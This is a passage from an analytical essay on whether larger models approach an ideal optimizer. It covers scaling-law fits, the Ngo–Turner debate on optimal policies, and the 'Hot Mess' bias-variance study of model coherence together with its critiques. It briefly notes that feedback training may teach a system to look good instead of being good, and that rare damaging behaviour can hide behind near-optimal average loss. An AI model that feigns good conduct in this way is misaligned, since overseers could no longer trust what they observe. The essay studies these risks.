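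The choice of path can substantially change the recommended model size. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that with ten times as much computation, developers should make models 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted a different path, concluded that model size and the number of tokens should each grow about 3.2-fold. They attributed much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan and colleagues hadn't adjusted to the length of each run.

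The constant is also hard to estimate from finite models. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data of Hoffmann and colleagues and got 1.82 instead of 1.69. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the original formula gives a loss 0.25 above its limit, while the refitted formula gives a loss 0.16 above its limit. Both fits describe the observed models fairly well.

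Still, if developers fitted laws to several quite different paths on the same text and kept getting the same constant, that would be good evidence of a shared endpoint. Agreement across very different kinds of model would be even stronger evidence.

### How close is close enough?

Wentworth doesn't claim that current networks are close to the ideal. *Alignment By Default* says that simulating physics requires passing around far more information than real systems will be able to handle for the foreseeable future, so until then good predictors should use natural abstractions, which are summaries of the information that matters at a distance. For example, the concept "tree" leaves out the positions of the molecules because noise wipes out their effects on anything far away.

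*Alignment By Default* gives about a 70 percent chance that a broad class of predictive systems will represent human values in some simple way, but only about a 10 percent chance that alignment will happen by default. The second estimate is lower partly because training on human feedback may teach a system to look good instead of being good. So on Wentworth's account, a network may have useful concepts because it is *not* close to the ideal. In the discussion of the one-sentence argument, Wentworth said that a method might work on weak systems and still fail as they approach the limit.

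Another commenter noted that the data matter as well as the model. If the data record only which side a coin landed on, a random number generator predicts as well as a physics simulation and takes much less compute. Detailed video of the coin in flight might make the simulation worthwhile. In both cases the best predictor's outputs may match those of Bayesian updating on physics, but a model has little to gain from computing anything like that unless it is trained on data like the video.

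Average loss can also hide the behaviour we care about. Suppose a model is almost perfect except in one situation per million tokens, where it gives the correct continuation a probability about 22,000 times too small. That adds 10 to the loss on that token but only 0.00001 to the average. If the rare situation is a chance to do serious damage, we can learn almost nothing about how the model behaves there from its average loss being near the optimum.

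Richard Ngo objects to this whole style of reasoning. In an exchange with Alex Turner, who had proved theorems about optimal policies, Ngo argued that infinite-compute ideals often model something other than intelligence, rather than modelling intelligence inaccurately. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible program, is brute-force search, and an optimal policy stored as a table of situations and actions is a cheat sheet. Both match intelligent behaviour in the limit, but in a way that no real system could. Ngo suggested that the optimal arrangement of a human's neurons would probably include vast knowledge at birth, and that we can learn nothing from this about how actual people behave.

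Turner replied that ideals are useful for ruling things out. Turner couldn't predict how the chess champion Garry Kasparov would open a game, but was sure that Kasparov wouldn't allow checkmate in two moves. Similarly, Turner argued, if a moderately clever observer can see that a policy is bad, a much more capable agent should see it too. In a later addition to the thread, Turner conceded Ngo's main point and called the focus on optimal policies a serious error, but maintained that the theorems could apply to the goals an agent uses in its planning.

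The kernel with unlimited data resembles Ngo's cheat sheet because it reaches the best predictions by comparing each new case with stored ones. But the objection doesn't apply to every infinite limit. Early in training, muP networks of moderate width gave nearly the same outputs as wider ones, so in that case the infinite network described the finite ones well. An infinite limit is misleading when the ideal relies on a resource that real systems lack, but much less so when the relevant behaviour appears long before the limit.

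A related objection is that training need not reach the optimum. In another online discussion, a critic imagined a gunsmith who knows about natural selection but not about biology, and who concludes that wolves will evolve sniper rifles because the rifles would give them an enormous advantage. They won't, because no series of mutations leads there. Gradient descent is limited in a similar way because it responds only to what happens during training. Suppose a video game awards a million points for a particular sequence of 300 actions, with ten choices at each step. An agent that acts at random has a $10^{-300}$ chance of finding the sequence in one attempt, and unless it finds the sequence, it never gets the reward that would teach it to repeat those actions.

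The other participant answered that agents trained on a game usually score well from a new starting position, so it is reasonable to expect behaviour that at least resembles the pursuit of reward. This reasonably supports the weaker claim that agents perform well near their training conditions, but such performance falls well short of the optimum that the selection theorems require.

### Do larger models act more coherently?

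We can partly test the premise of closeness by measuring whether larger models behave more like consistent optimizers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this by asking how much of a model's error is systematic. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that always chooses the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0. The variance here comes from sampling the model's answers, and sometimes from changing the examples in its prompt. The trained model stays the same, so this differs from the variance between random starting weights discussed earlier.

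They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of a model's error when the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions also tend to prompt longer reasoning, so they compared different attempts at the same question. Variance made up a much larger share of the error in attempts of above-median length, although average accuracy was similar.

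On general-knowledge questions, Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters made fewer errors as they got larger. The remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the latter trend as noisy.

In a more controlled experiment, small transformers learned to imitate each step of an optimizer as it minimized a bowl-shaped function whose curvature was 50 times greater in some directions than in others. Each transformer then produced its own series of steps from new starting points. As the transformers grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they improved more at heading for the lowest point than at reaching it reliably. They had trained only on the optimizer's trajectories, so they had no practice in recovering from their own mistakes, which may have increased the variance.

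These results don't show that larger models are moving away from an optimum. If squared bias falls tenfold and variance halves each time a model gets ten times larger, its expected squared error still falls.

| Relative size | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.05 | 0.058 | 86% |
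| 1,000 | 0.0008 | 0.025 | 0.026 | 97% |

In this invented example, the models' error goes to zero, so they approach perfect performance even as their error-incoherence approaches 100 percent. Error-incoherence describes the errors that remain but doesn't measure how many there are.

This is close to the complaint in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), a post by a writer called RobertM. RobertM argues that the technical definition is uninteresting, and that the paper and its publicity slide between it and the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". A single pass-or-fail software test supports the point. If a model passes with probability $p$, its squared error averages $1-p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so its error-incoherence is exactly $p$. A model that improves from passing 20 percent of the time to 80 percent becomes four times as incoherent by this measure. (The multiple-choice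 results use a different formula, for which this simple relation doesn't hold.)

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) argues that the experiments don't settle that paper's conclusion, and discusses the link between long reasoning and inconsistent errors. The comparison between attempts at the same question answers part of that worry. It can't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because reasoning may also run longer on attempts where it has already become confused.

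One comment under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* called the premise ridiculous, since the industry is building models that stay on course for longer. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), by the evaluation organization METR, gives good evidence for that trend. It estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although METR later cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. The two findings are compatible, because a model can complete longer tasks than its predecessor and still fail unpredictably on tasks at the edge of its ability.

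Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to doubt that scale produces optimizers. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each output influences the next, and almost no dynamical systems act as optimizers of a fixed goal. I find this argument weak on its own, because almost no dynamical systems write grammatical English either, and training produces ones that do. I find their other argument more convincing, that random errors build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. When they averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, while the bias stayed the same. A model that acts in the world usually can't average over attempts in this way, because it can't undo its actions.

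Their discussion also argues that models approach an optimum. They worry that as capability increases, any difference between the training objective and what the developers intended will come to dominate the error, because both the variance and the model's deviation from its training objective will go to zero. This assumes a path on which both vanish. Their experiments are consistent with such a path but can't establish it, since they cover a limited range of sizes. The models are also well behind current ones, since Anthropic dates the research to the summer of 2025.

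Neither Hägele and colleagues nor METR varied the scaling rule. The Qwen3 models were scaled by whatever rule their developer chose, and the models in METR's comparison differ in data and training methods as well as size. To find out whether the trend in coherence depends on the limit, someone would have to train the same family of models under two parameterizations, match the two versions in loss, and repeat the measurements at each width.
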